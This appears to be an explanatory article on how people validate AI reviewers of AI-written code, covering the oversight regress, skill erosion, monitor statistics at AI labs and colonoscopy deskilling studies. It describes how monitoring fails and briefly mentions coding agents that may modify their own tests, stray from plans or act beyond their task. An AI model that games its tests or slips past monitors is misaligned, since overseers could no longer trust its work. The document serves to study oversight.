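# Who validates the validator: human oversight of AI that reviews AI

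## What is the problem of validating the validator?

AI systems now check much of the work that other AI systems produce. Regulators usually want a person to decide how far to rely on those checks. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Validating the validator means finding out whether the checkers, human or machine, catch the errors they are meant to catch.

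Suppose an AI system writes a change to a subscription company's billing software. A second AI system reads the change and either passes it or returns it with objections. An engineer then looks at the change and the verdict, and approves the change for release. The first and last steps are already routine at Google. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes the company's report that AI generates 75 percent of its new code and that engineers approve it.

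A validator is the person or system whose judgement decides whether a piece of work passes. The subscription company has two. The second AI system is an AI reviewer, meaning an AI system that checks, grades or criticises the output of another, and the engineer is a human validator. Some human validators approve the work itself. Others approve only the AI reviewer's verdict, so a change can reach customers without any person having read it. Any validator can pass a faulty change or reject a sound one, which is a false alarm, and either error can happen through an honest mistake, without any deception by an AI.

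The engineer's approval is hard to trust for two reasons. First, every validator needs a validator. This problem is logical and would exist even if nobody's abilities ever changed. Second, the engineer's ability to recognise faulty code may weaken over the years, because it came from writing and repairing code, which AI now does.

### Every validator needs a validator

Suppose the engineer relies on the AI reviewer. To justify this, she might have a third AI system grade the reviewer's verdicts, but then she needs a reason to rely on the grader, and adding a fourth system would raise the same question again. This is the oversight regress, in which establishing each validator's reliability takes another validator.

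The problem is older than computers. The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards, and in Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon thinks it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) called this "an infinite regress of guardians." He added that even if each guard can watch several others, so that infinitely many aren't needed, the capacity for guarding may run out.

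A chain of checks can go on for ever, loop back on itself (the reviewer vouches for the engineer, who vouches for the reviewer), or stop at something that people accept without a further check. In working organisations the chain stops somewhere, and Hurwicz thought it often stopped at a decent place. Some rules need no human guard because a device enforces them, such as spikes that slash the tyres of a car leaving by the wrong exit. Some officials enforce rules because they believe it is right. But Hurwicz was mostly concerned with guardians who might cheat, and even an honest engineer can overlook a fault.

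*FormalJudge* (2026), a proposal to check AI agents with mathematical proofs, objects that when one language model judges another, one probabilistic system is supervising another, so the unreliability remains. That seems too sweeping, since two unreliable checks can work better than one if they fail on different cases. Li and colleagues prove a narrower limit. If two situations leave exactly the same record, but the AI has drifted from its goal in only one, a monitor that reads only the record must give the same verdict on both and so be wrong about one. More monitors reading the same record will not help. The paper's example is a bibliography entry, which can look complete whether or not the cited paper exists, and only a search of the literature can show whether it does. In the billing example, if the finance department has agreed on a refund rule that nobody wrote down, ten AI reviewers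 reading the code will not discover that the code breaks it.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) makes a much stronger claim, that supervising advanced AI with more advanced AI can never certify every system in the chain: "A finite tower always has an uncertified top." The argument is based on results in logic about what no general procedure can decide. Even if the proof holds, it concerns guarantees about hypothetical systems. The subscription company only needs a decent estimate of how often its reviewer misses faults in billing code, and it can measure that even though the regress rules out certainty at the top of the chain.

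### Bainbridge's argument

In practice the chain usually stops at a person, and the second difficulty is that this person can lose the skill needed to oversee the AI. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article from July 2026, argues that people build and keep this skill through practice, and that the AI now does the work that gave them that practice. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made the original argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about people who supervise automated industrial plants and aircraft. Her argument runs roughly as follows.

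Designers automate because they regard the human operator as unreliable. They automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which is monitoring the automatic system and taking control when it does not work.

Taking control requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting with a few smooth actions, but after a long period of only watching, they may make it swing back and forth around the target as an inexperienced operator would. Knowledge also fades, because people recall most easily what they use often. Bainbridge held that this knowledge develops only through use and feedback. Classroom teaching without practical exercises does not replace that experience. Operators also take over when something is already wrong with the plant, so they need more skill than usual.

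The first people to supervise an automated plant are former manual operators. They can live off skills they already have. Bainbridge reported a concern that later generations cannot be expected to have those skills at all. (Skill erosion, strictly, is the loss of an ability that a person once had. A newcomer who never acquired it has a different history, though the plant ends up with the same gap.)

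Operators cannot be relied on to watch the plant and call for help, because vigilance studies had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The plant therefore needs an automatic alarm, but Bainbridge then asks "who notices when the alarm system is not working properly". This is the oversight regress again, this time arising from a psychological limit. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

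Bainbridge sees a more serious irony in asking an operator to confirm that a computer is doing a job well when the company installed it because it does that job better than the operator. A person cannot follow the computer's decisions in real time, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if human judgement was inadequate for making the decisions, it is a doubtful standard for accepting them. Bainbridge calls this checking "an impossible task". She concludes that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training the people who would step in.

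Not all of this applies to software. Much of Bainbridge's worry was about speed, and she closed by observing that people working without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. An engineer can usually spend an afternoon on a suspicious change. But the problems of fading knowledge, a next generation that never acquires it, and an alarm that nobody monitors still apply.

One reply to Bainbridge is that checking work is easier than doing it, which is true for some tasks. Marc Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, a proposed set of working rules for teams that use AI, gives the example of a developer who could not write the best possible sorting program but can verify that one works. This is right for sorting, because the developer can run the program and see whether the output is in order. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on AI and university mathematics, separates such bounded checks from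 unbounded ones. Where no quick check exists, verifying an argument takes the full competence needed to produce it, and these are also the tasks on which AI is most useful. Bara acknowledges a similar "validation paradox", in which organisations adopt AI to relieve their most skilled people and then need those people's skills to check its output. Bainbridge's argument is therefore weak for a sorting routine but strong for a billing rule that has to fit years of half-documented commercial practice, provided that skill really does fade among people who work with AI. Medicine supplies some early evidence that it does.

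### Four ways a human validator fails

If the AI reviewer passes a change that charges some customers twice, and the engineer approves it, there are at least four possible explanations.

The reviewer may have lost the skill of finding errors herself. If so, she would still miss the fault if she reviewed the same change without time pressure, with all the background and no verdict attached. Her unaided detection is the share of errors she finds without AI help. Bara expects this share to decline unnoticed over months in senior people who used to be good at catching AI errors.

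Or she would have found the fault on that quiet morning if the reviewer's approval hadn't stopped her looking. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's verdict, or its lack of a warning, without enough scrutiny. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the research. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) summarises that review as showing that people miss problems an imperfect aid fails to flag and follow its wrong advice. Experts do this too, and neither training nor instructions have prevented it.

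A third possibility is that she had the skill and the scepticism but had not followed the situation. An AI agent, a system that carries out many steps by itself, may have tried several designs, dropped two of them and altered a shared file before it presented the change. The engineer sees only the result. The manual operators Bainbridge described came into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for what the plant was doing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research describing developers as "cognitively distant from the code they must review", which makes even simple problems hard to find and fix.

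The reviewer may also have had too much to read, and given only two minutes to her eightieth change of the day. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output where errors are very costly, observes that oversight rules assume reviewers can scrutinise everything they approve, whatever the volume. The same paper cites an analysis of more than two million preprints in which authors who adopted language models increased their output by between 23.7 and 89.3 percent. Their readers did not gain a matching amount of time. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in AI applications, uses the term "ceremonial review" for the result, in which reviewers continue to sign off after they have stopped questioning the evidence.

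Gan and Gan separate the first three of these explanations, which need different remedies, and model only lost skill. More time helps an overloaded engineer but does little for one who no longer knows what a billing fault looks like. Hiding the AI reviewer's verdict until the engineer has formed her own view helps only against automation bias. In real work these failures surely mix, since a person with two minutes will lean on the verdict, but how they mix is mostly unknown. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, most work in the field is conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, and researchers have only begun to look at how people oversee AI in their jobs.

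### Why ordinary results hide the difference

Suppose the AI writes 1,000 changes and 50 of them are faulty. The AI reviewer catches 90 percent of the faulty ones, which is 45, and raises no false alarms. That leaves 955 changes for the engineer, five of them faulty. An engineer who catches 60 percent of those five lets two through, while one who catches 20 percent lets four through. The table also shows the results if the AI reviewer stopped working and all 1,000 changes went straight to the engineer, assuming each engineer's catch rate stays the same and neither raises false alarms.

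| | Engineer who catches 60% | Engineer who catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| AI reviewer working: faulty changes let through | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Share of released changes that are sound | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| AI reviewer not working: faulty changes let through | 20 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Share of released changes that are sound | 97.9% | 96.0% |

The weaker engineer has a third of the other's ability, but in ordinary operation the company sees 99.6 percent instead of 99.8. An engineer who approved everything unread would still score 99.5 percent. The company can't even measure these figures accurately, because it learns of a missed fault only when the fault causes trouble, perhaps months later, and somebody traces it back to the change.

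Five faults are also too few to judge anyone by. If each engineer checks a separate batch like this one, and catches or misses each fault independently of the others, the weaker engineer catches at least as many faults as the stronger one about one time in seven. Counting rejections does not help much either. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether people disagree with an AI agent less often over time, as a possible sign of growing acquiescence. But the company would also see rejections drop from three to one in 955 if its AI had begun to write better code.

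The arithmetic holds only if the engineer is as good at finding the five faults the AI reviewer missed as at finding any others. If she misses them for the same reason the AI did (a shared error), she will catch fewer than 60 percent of them. People also tend to miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare.

When the AI reviewer fails, the gap between the engineers grows from two faulty changes to twenty. The company could not have told from its ordinary records which engineer it had. Gan and Gan argue more generally that a measurement taken while the aid is working cannot show whether the person's own ability is growing or shrinking.

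### The proposed remedies

*VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control and says that whoever relies on it should test its timing, effectiveness and the ways it fails. In a short section headed "Who Validates the Validator?", Bara makes three suggestions, none of which he has tried in the field. Teams can regularly do some work without AI to see what people can still do unaided. Outside reviewers can audit whether the checking works. A company can also use planted errors, which are known faults put into the work on purpose to see whether a validator finds them.

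Other proposals start with the AI reviewer. A company can test it against reference answers, the verdicts the company treats as correct for scoring, or add further layers of review. It can also examine reviewers, human or AI, before relying on them. A comprehension audit would go further and require the people responsible for AI-produced work to explain it to auditors without AI help. Researchers also work on scalable oversight, which aims to let limited human judgement supervise AI systems that may outperform people at the task. Some methods give the human validator an AI critic that points out flaws, or two AI debaters that argue opposite sides. Others pass human judgement along a chain of AI overseers, each supervising a more capable system than itself.

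## How much do people still check when AI reviews AI's work?

Engineers at the large AI companies still approve the code that AI writes, but there is little public information about how closely they read it. The available evidence consists of figures the companies publish about themselves, some counts of reviews on open-source projects, and a few surveys and interviews with developers. It suggests that each person is now responsible for much more code than a few years ago, but it is harder to establish whether each change is checked less well.

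### What AI developers report

In June 2026, *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, put Claude's share of the code that the company merges (adds to the shared version everyone works from) at more than 80 percent, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The company's leaders have publicly said 90 percent or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it ignores quality. But quantity is a large part of the problem for reviewers, since an engineer who used to answer for 200 lines a day, for example, would now answer for 1,600.

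The article says that human code review has become a new bottleneck at the company. It cites Amdahl's law, which holds that the parts of a process that haven't been sped up limit the pace of the whole. Fortune (2026) reports a similar account from Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Once the agent had removed the delay in writing code, review became the constraint, and Anthropic gave review to a team of Claude instances. As an example of the new pace, Cherny described a developer who used Claude to rewrite Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, in a different programming language. The rewrite took six days, and Cherny estimated that a team of engineers would have needed about a year. One person could hardly have read that much code carefully in six days.

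In September 2026 Anthropic added a measure of research work that uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no person involved). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1 percent in February. AI at least collaborates with people in more than 90 percent of the work, and none of the measured work is at AL5.

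"Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out that this definition does not require the person to understand the work. Someone who approved everything after a glance could still count as supervising. The 26 percent figure estimates how people and Claude divided the tasks. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, drawing on internal records such as Slack messages, so the figure is also an AI's judgement of AI work.

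Claude's success rate, also reported in the June article, has the same weakness. Anthropic's staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often over the past year. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judges each session, counting it as a success if the agent clearly did the job without needing corrections. Much of the gain is probably real, since the models also improved quickly on tests with fixed answers. But the rate could also rise because engineers read the work less closely and so make fewer corrections.

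Individual researchers have been blunter. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". A pseudonymous OpenAI researcher known as roon posted that staff had no real choice but to ask a second copy of Astra, the company's newest flagship model, to read what the first had produced. He thought people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. These remarks describe a way of working in which only the AI reviewer reads the code, but two remarks can't show how common it is.

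Cherny has also published a scale of steps by which companies adopt AI, and he places Anthropic on the third step, moving toward the fourth. Bodkin and colleagues write that people on the third step manage by exception, meaning they look at work when something flags it. Automatic reviews and limits on what the agents receive provide the routine safeguards. On the fourth step, agents start most of the other agents, and hundreds or thousands run at once.

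### What the automatic reviewer leaves for a person

At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes to the company's code for bugs, security flaws and other defects before the changes can merge. In a typical arrangement, an engineer who then opens a change sees the added and deleted lines, any test results and the AI reviewer's comments. If the AI reviewer found nothing, she sees an approval or no comments, whether it checked the code properly or missed a fault.

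Anthropic has published one result on how well its reviewer works. The company re-examined the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that an automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of them before they reached users. That is a respectable result because the checks in place at the time had missed these bugs, but about two thirds would still have got through.

The result covers only bugs that caused an incident and that somebody traced to their source. Anthropic gives no false alarm rate, and a reviewer that objected to every change would have caught all of the bugs. The figure also may not apply to present practice. Anthropic presents the faulty code as the work of its engineers and says that Claude catches mistakes they missed, but Claude now writes most of the code. If Claude misreads a requirement when writing a change, it may misread it again when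 reviewing the change, and could then catch less than a third of the bugs. It could also catch more if its typical mistakes are easier to see.

A company that uses coding agents has to check what they do as well as what they write, because an agent can delete files or reach outside systems while producing a good code change. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automatic monitor examines every action before it happens, usually within seconds. Of more than a billion decisions that month, it blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000. A second system checks the agents' activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, of which about 50 reach a person.

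So people see one in every 2,000 of the transcripts that the system has already marked as worth another look. Fifty may be enough if the automatic ranking puts the worst cases at the top. The people who read those 50 are badly placed to find out whether it does, because they see only what the ranking sends them. (These monitors look for dangerous behaviour, so the ratio does not describe how Anthropic handles ordinary bugs.)

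Outside the AI companies, developers usually approve an agent's actions themselves, one request at a time. Mitchell and colleagues describe the "approval fatigue" that follows when people click through one request after another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who work with coding agents, however, cites Claude Code usage data showing that experienced users turned on automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have learned when to pay attention, which would be a sensible use of limited time. The paper also notes that little is known about whether developers who read an agent's code carefully are equally careful when approving its actions.

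### Reviews and comments on GitHub

The most detailed count of human review comes from GitHub, a website where developers keep and share code. To change a project there, a developer opens a pull request, which shows the proposed changes so that others can comment before they are merged into the project. Bodkin and colleagues studied pull requests in 2,135 repositories, which hold projects' code, belonging to 224 organisations that do prominent AI work. They compared October 2025 to June 2026 with the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were common. Each quarter had between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests. The researchers gave each request eight weeks from submission to collect reviews, so that older ones had no extra time.

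The researchers separated pull requests that carried traces of AI, such as an automatic footer or an agent's account name, from those that did not. They also set apart 42 "fleet operators", accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, but draw no conclusion about whether these accounts use AI. A pull request counts as reviewed if at least one person other than its author formally reviewed it. The figures below are for March 2024 and June 2026.

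| Pull requests | Reviewed, every request counted equally | Reviewed, repositories weighted by contributors | Human comments per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trace of AI, 2024 | 78.0% | 74.1% | 3.90 |
| No trace of AI, 2026 | 78.8% | 78.2% | 1.82 |
| Trace of AI, 2026 | 71.2% | 78.1% | 1.44 |
| Fleet operators, 2024 | 48.2% | 42.7% | 1.35 |
| Fleet operators, 2026 | 19.8% | 43.9% | 0.80 |

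When every change counts equally, people review AI-written changes less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points over the study period. The gap disappears when the researchers weight each repository by its number of active core developers. For example, suppose people review 80 of the 100 AI-written changes merged in a ten-person project, and 100 of the 200 merged in a two-person project. Counting every change equally gives 180 reviews out of 300, or 60 percent. Weighting by developers gives 75 percent, because ten of the twelve developers work on the project with the 80 percent review rate. The unweighted figure is better for estimating how much unreviewed code exists, while the weighted one is closer to what happens in a typical developer's project. By the weighted measure, projects do not seem to treat AI-written changes more casually than others.

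The fleet operators' figures need similar care. Their rate fell from 48 to 20 percent, but the weighted rate rose slightly, with wide margins of error. Among the 332 repositories that were active in every quarter, the rate in June 2026 was 44 percent. Most of the fall therefore comes from repositories that were not active throughout. Fleet operators' share of merged pull requests did grow, from 4.7 percent in early 2024 to 15.2 percent in spring 2026.

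Across all groups, people reviewed 77 percent of the pull requests merged in March 2024 and 68 percent of those merged in June 2026. About 16,000 pull requests were merged without a review by another person in June 2026, compared with about 4,200 in March 2024. A good part of the increase came from growth in the number of active repositories in the study, which had more than doubled by June 2026. Some of the 16,000 will have had an AI reviewer, since the researchers did not count reviews by bots as human.

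Comments changed more than review rates did. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 46 percent of their early 2024 level on changes without traces of AI, and to 36 percent of that level on changes with them. Bodkin and colleagues call this "suggestive of reduced attention by human reviewers". Their tables also allow a milder reading, because the changes became longer. In early 2024, a reviewed pull request without traces of AI had about 370 changed lines and drew about 1.45 comments. In June 2026, it had about 600 lines and drew 1.1 comments, while one with traces of AI had about 770 lines and also drew 1.1. Reviewers wrote about a quarter fewer comments per change, and the rest of the decline in comments per thousand lines came from the changes being longer.

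A drop in comments per line does not necessarily mean that people understand the code less. The line counts include automatically generated files, which nobody needs to discuss. An AI reviewer may have dealt with the small errors before a person looked, or the code may have had fewer errors to begin with. The comment count also leaves out reviewers' closing summaries and any discussion elsewhere. Nor does a steady review rate prove that checking is sound, since one click on "approve" counts as much as an afternoon's work. Bodkin and colleagues accept both points and propose such counts only as a guide to where an auditor should look. The comment rate fell almost as far on changes without traces of AI, but this does not rule out AI as a cause of the decline. Many tools leave no trace, so the 17 percent of pull requests with detected AI use is a minimum, and the comparison group surely contains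 AI-written code.

A project could track its revert rate, the share of merged changes that it later undoes. If it merges three times as much code and this rate stays flat, review may still have become worse. Developers revert a change only after somebody notices a problem, so a team that has become worse at noticing problems will also revert less. The rate could also stay flat if the AI wrote better code while people reviewed it less well, or if developers fixed faults with new changes instead of reverting the old ones.

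The study applies only partly to companies such as Anthropic, because it covers public projects and leaves out organisations whose methods hide AI use. Even in these public projects, the median output among 337 regular contributors rose from about 6,300 lines in the first quarter of 2024 to 17,700 in the second quarter of 2026.

### How developers decide what to read

Some developers face far larger increases. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites an engineer whose weekly output rose from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000 after adopting coding agents. Reading that much code carefully would take 25 to 50 hours a week, even at an optimistic 400 lines an hour. Exhaustive code review was not realistic in the project the case study describes. The people in charge kept a rulebook for the agents, added to it when something went wrong, and turned each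 confirmed fault into a test that would catch it next time.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* examines what people do in this position, based on interviews that Microsoft researchers held with 17 developers in July and August 2025. Most of them had at least seven years of programming experience. The developers did a lot of their oversight before the agent started, by writing standing instructions, agreeing on a plan and cutting the task into small pieces. They rarely watched the agent at work. They reviewed the result afterwards, and the researchers identified four shortcuts in these reviews.

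Many of the developers judged the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it. Reading a plan takes much less time than reading the code, but an agent can depart from its plan. Some of the same developers complained that agents go off on tangents.

Several treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. One thought that if people took full responsibility for the tests, they would not need to look at the code. This could work well where the tests capture everything that matters, as with a sorting routine. But the agent often writes the tests too, and the case study warns that coding agents may modify their own tests. Tests will also probably miss anything left out of the requirements, such as the finance department's refund rule if nobody wrote it down.

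Developers also skimmed function names, the agent's summary of its changes, or a diagram they had asked it to draw. One compared the agent's work with its stated reasons and was satisfied if the two matched. This check can catch an agent that strayed from its task, but is less likely to catch one that did what it said for a mistaken reason.

The last shortcut was to trust the agent in areas the developer did not know well, where the developer is least able to catch an error. One participant released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month before. He had reviewed every line, and "they looked legit", but by his own account he was no judge of Go, so his review gave him little assurance. Another participant gave the same request to two different agents and felt more confident when their answers agreed. This is an informal version of having AI review AI, and it too can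 miss errors that both agents make.

The researchers regard these shortcuts as unavoidable rather than lazy, because they think an agent will always produce more than a person can follow. People also checked more when the stakes were higher. One developer who works on parts of a larger system said he reads and approves every line, because colleagues rely on him to know how the code works. Another lets the agent "run wild" on prototypes. These findings are based on self-reports from 17 people, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft. They were using the agents of summer 2025, mostly on small tasks. Someone overseeing the agents of late 2026 on day-long tasks would presumably have to rely on the shortcuts more.

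Experienced users of coding agents seem to know the risk they are taking. *Hedwig* (2026), a proposal for adjusting how much freedom these agents have, includes a survey of 21 such users. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 about losing their understanding of the code. Yet 11 preferred the agent to check in only at important milestones, and two more wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened.

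## Does relying on AI weaken the people who must check it?

Relying on AI probably weakens the skills of people who use it while they are still learning. For people who already have the skill, the evidence conflicts. After clinics in Poland introduced AI, experienced doctors there found fewer growths when working without it, but studies in Norway and Japan found no such decline. The people in these studies did a task with AI's help, whereas the engineer in the billing example mostly reads and approves, so applying the findings to her requires further argument.

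*AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on medical training, distinguishes several ways of ending up without a skill. Deskilling means skill erosion, never-skilling means failing to develop a skill that should have formed, and mis-skilling means acquiring a flawed skill that looks like real learning.

Researchers need different tests for skill erosion, skills that never formed, and automation bias. To show skill erosion, they have to test the same people without AI before and after a period of using it. To show that a skill never formed, they have to compare people who learned with AI to people who learned without it. Automation bias appears while the AI is giving verdicts and should mostly go away once the AI is off. People who are used to AI may also look less hard when it is off, even though they could still find the fault if they tried. Researchers who test unaided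 work can easily mistake this for skill erosion, but a bad habit is presumably quicker to fix than a lost skill.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspected growths on the video. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues examined how doctors who regularly worked with such a system performed when it was off (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025).

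Four Polish centres introduced the AI in November and December 2021 as part of a trial in which the system ran on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI arrived, to give people time to get used to it. The 19 endoscopists (doctors who perform colonoscopies) had each done more than 2,000 of these examinations and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

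Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 percent). Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent). The fall of 6.0 percentage points has a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is quite uncertain. The rate fell at all four centres. After the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex, the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31 percent lower.

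This rate depends both on how well doctors detect adenomas unaided and on how many patients have one, which nobody knows. If 40 percent of patients had an adenoma in both periods, the doctors found one in 71 percent of those patients before the AI arrived and in 56 percent afterwards. But if the share fell to about 32 percent in the second period, the same results would mean that the doctors' unaided detection had hardly changed.

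Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which lowers the expected rate, and more of them were men, which raises it. The adjustment roughly accounts for these differences. It accounts less well for the reasons for the examinations, which were unknown for 37 percent of patients.

The doctors' workload rose during the study, from 795 examinations before the AI arrived to 1,382 afterwards, counting those with and without AI. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), a collection of expert reactions, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that the doctors may have found fewer adenomas because they had less time or were more tired. The study had no data on how long they spent inspecting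 the bowel, which would have helped to test this. It also had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI, so a seasonal or general decline in detection would look the same as an effect of AI.

Another reason for doubt is that in the second period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of the examinations they did with AI, below the 28.4 percent they had managed before they had any AI (though this difference could be chance). Earlier randomised trials had found that AI raises the rate by about eight percentage points. Something such as the mix of patients or the workload may therefore have lowered detection both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials may have exaggerated AI's benefit, because if using AI makes doctors worse when they work without it, the trials compared AI with doctors who were performing below their normal level.

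The decline was also uneven. The rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent among the five women endoscopists and from 25.2 to 22.4 percent among the 14 men, whose change was small enough to be due to chance. Rates fell furthest at the two centres where they had been highest at the start. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. However, that would not explain why the average fell.

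Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues defend their short study period by arguing that such experienced people are unlikely to change much in a few months. Osmani uses a similar argument against their conclusion. He doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks the doctors may have changed their habits instead.

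The researchers similarly assume that over-reliance on AI left the doctors less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they had to decide without it. They cite an experiment in which people moved their eyes less while AI was helping them look for growths, and another in which physicians reading mammograms detected significantly less when they expected AI support. Reduced effort could explain both results without any loss of ability. Allan Tucker of Brunel University of London, another of the experts, describes the Polish result as automation bias. Strictly, the doctors had no AI verdict to defer to when they worked without AI, but a doctor used to seeing suspicious spots marked might still take an unmarked screen as a sign that nothing is there.

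In a letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe the change more mildly, as "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and attend to other parts, such as exposing more of the bowel wall to the camera. They think this becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the skills people need when the tool is missing or wrong. The Polish study has no data on whether the doctors became better at anything else. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors describe the work as hypothesis-generating and call for better trials to test whether the effect is real. That seems right, because the study is decent evidence that detection without AI fell at these four centres but weak evidence that AI eroded the doctors'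 skill.

### Studies that found no decline

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Norway that followed 13 endoscopists at three clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the Polish study. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp, meaning a growth of any kind, including an adenoma, of 5 millimetres or more.

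Six of the doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial. They found such a polyp in 28.3 percent of examinations before using AI, 26.7 percent while using it and 27.2 percent after losing it. The other seven had done between 100 and 1,000, and their rates were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 percent. Neither group's rate after losing the AI differed significantly from its rate before using it.

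The result for the experienced doctors offers only limited reassurance. It is compatible with anything from a fall of about five percentage points in their detection rate to a rise of about two, so it does not rule out a fall nearly as large as the Polish one. The AI also had not raised these doctors' detection rate while it was on. If they paid little attention to it, they had not come to rely on it.

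Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Any harm might therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. This would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill, since a doctor can go back to searching carefully as soon as the AI stops marking the screen. But five of the six experienced doctors did more than 100 examinations in the last phase, which may have been enough practice to rebuild some skill.

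The timing explanation does not easily account for the results of a Japanese study. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a centre that had installed AI in half of its endoscopy units from 2021 to 2023. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists took part. They did examinations both with and without AI throughout, much as the Polish doctors had after the AI arrived. The researchers matched patients examined with AI to similar patients examined without it, which left 4,712 colonoscopies. Doctors who already found adenomas in at least 25 percent of examinations kept improving when they worked without AI. The rest showed no significant change.

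| Study | Endoscopists | When they worked without AI | Detection without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, Poland | 19 experienced | On days when the AI was off | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, Norway | 6 experienced | After losing the AI altogether | 28.3% before, 27.2% after |
| Pedersen and colleagues, Norway | 7 less experienced | After losing the AI altogether | 31.9% before, 36.3% after |
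| Okumura and colleagues, Japan | 53, no novices | In units without AI, over three years | No decline |

The Japanese study had no group that never used AI. Doctors may improve over three years anyway, and AI could have slowed that improvement. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a favourable editorial, notes that the study covered one centre, included no beginners and had developers of the AI system on its team. *Reply to Henry and East*, the researchers' response to critics, says that studies of deskilling differ too much in length, participants and methods to allow definite conclusions.

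Together, these studies make it hard to argue that using an AI aid for a few months reliably weakens an expert's ability to see what is on a screen. They don't rule out smaller losses, or greater damage from years of heavier reliance.

### Which skills fade

Pilots have relied on automation for much longer, and a study by Casner and colleagues (2014), as summarised by Gan and Gan, suggests that they keep their manual control better than the cognitive skills that manual flight requires. The study tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. They could still handle the aircraft and scan the instruments fairly well, but many had trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step or recognising that an instrument had failed.

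Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand. Recent flying practice predicted their performance better than total flight experience or time since flight school. Long experience may therefore protect against skill loss less than people assume. An engineer who wrote code for 20 years and stopped two years ago could be rustier than her experience suggests.

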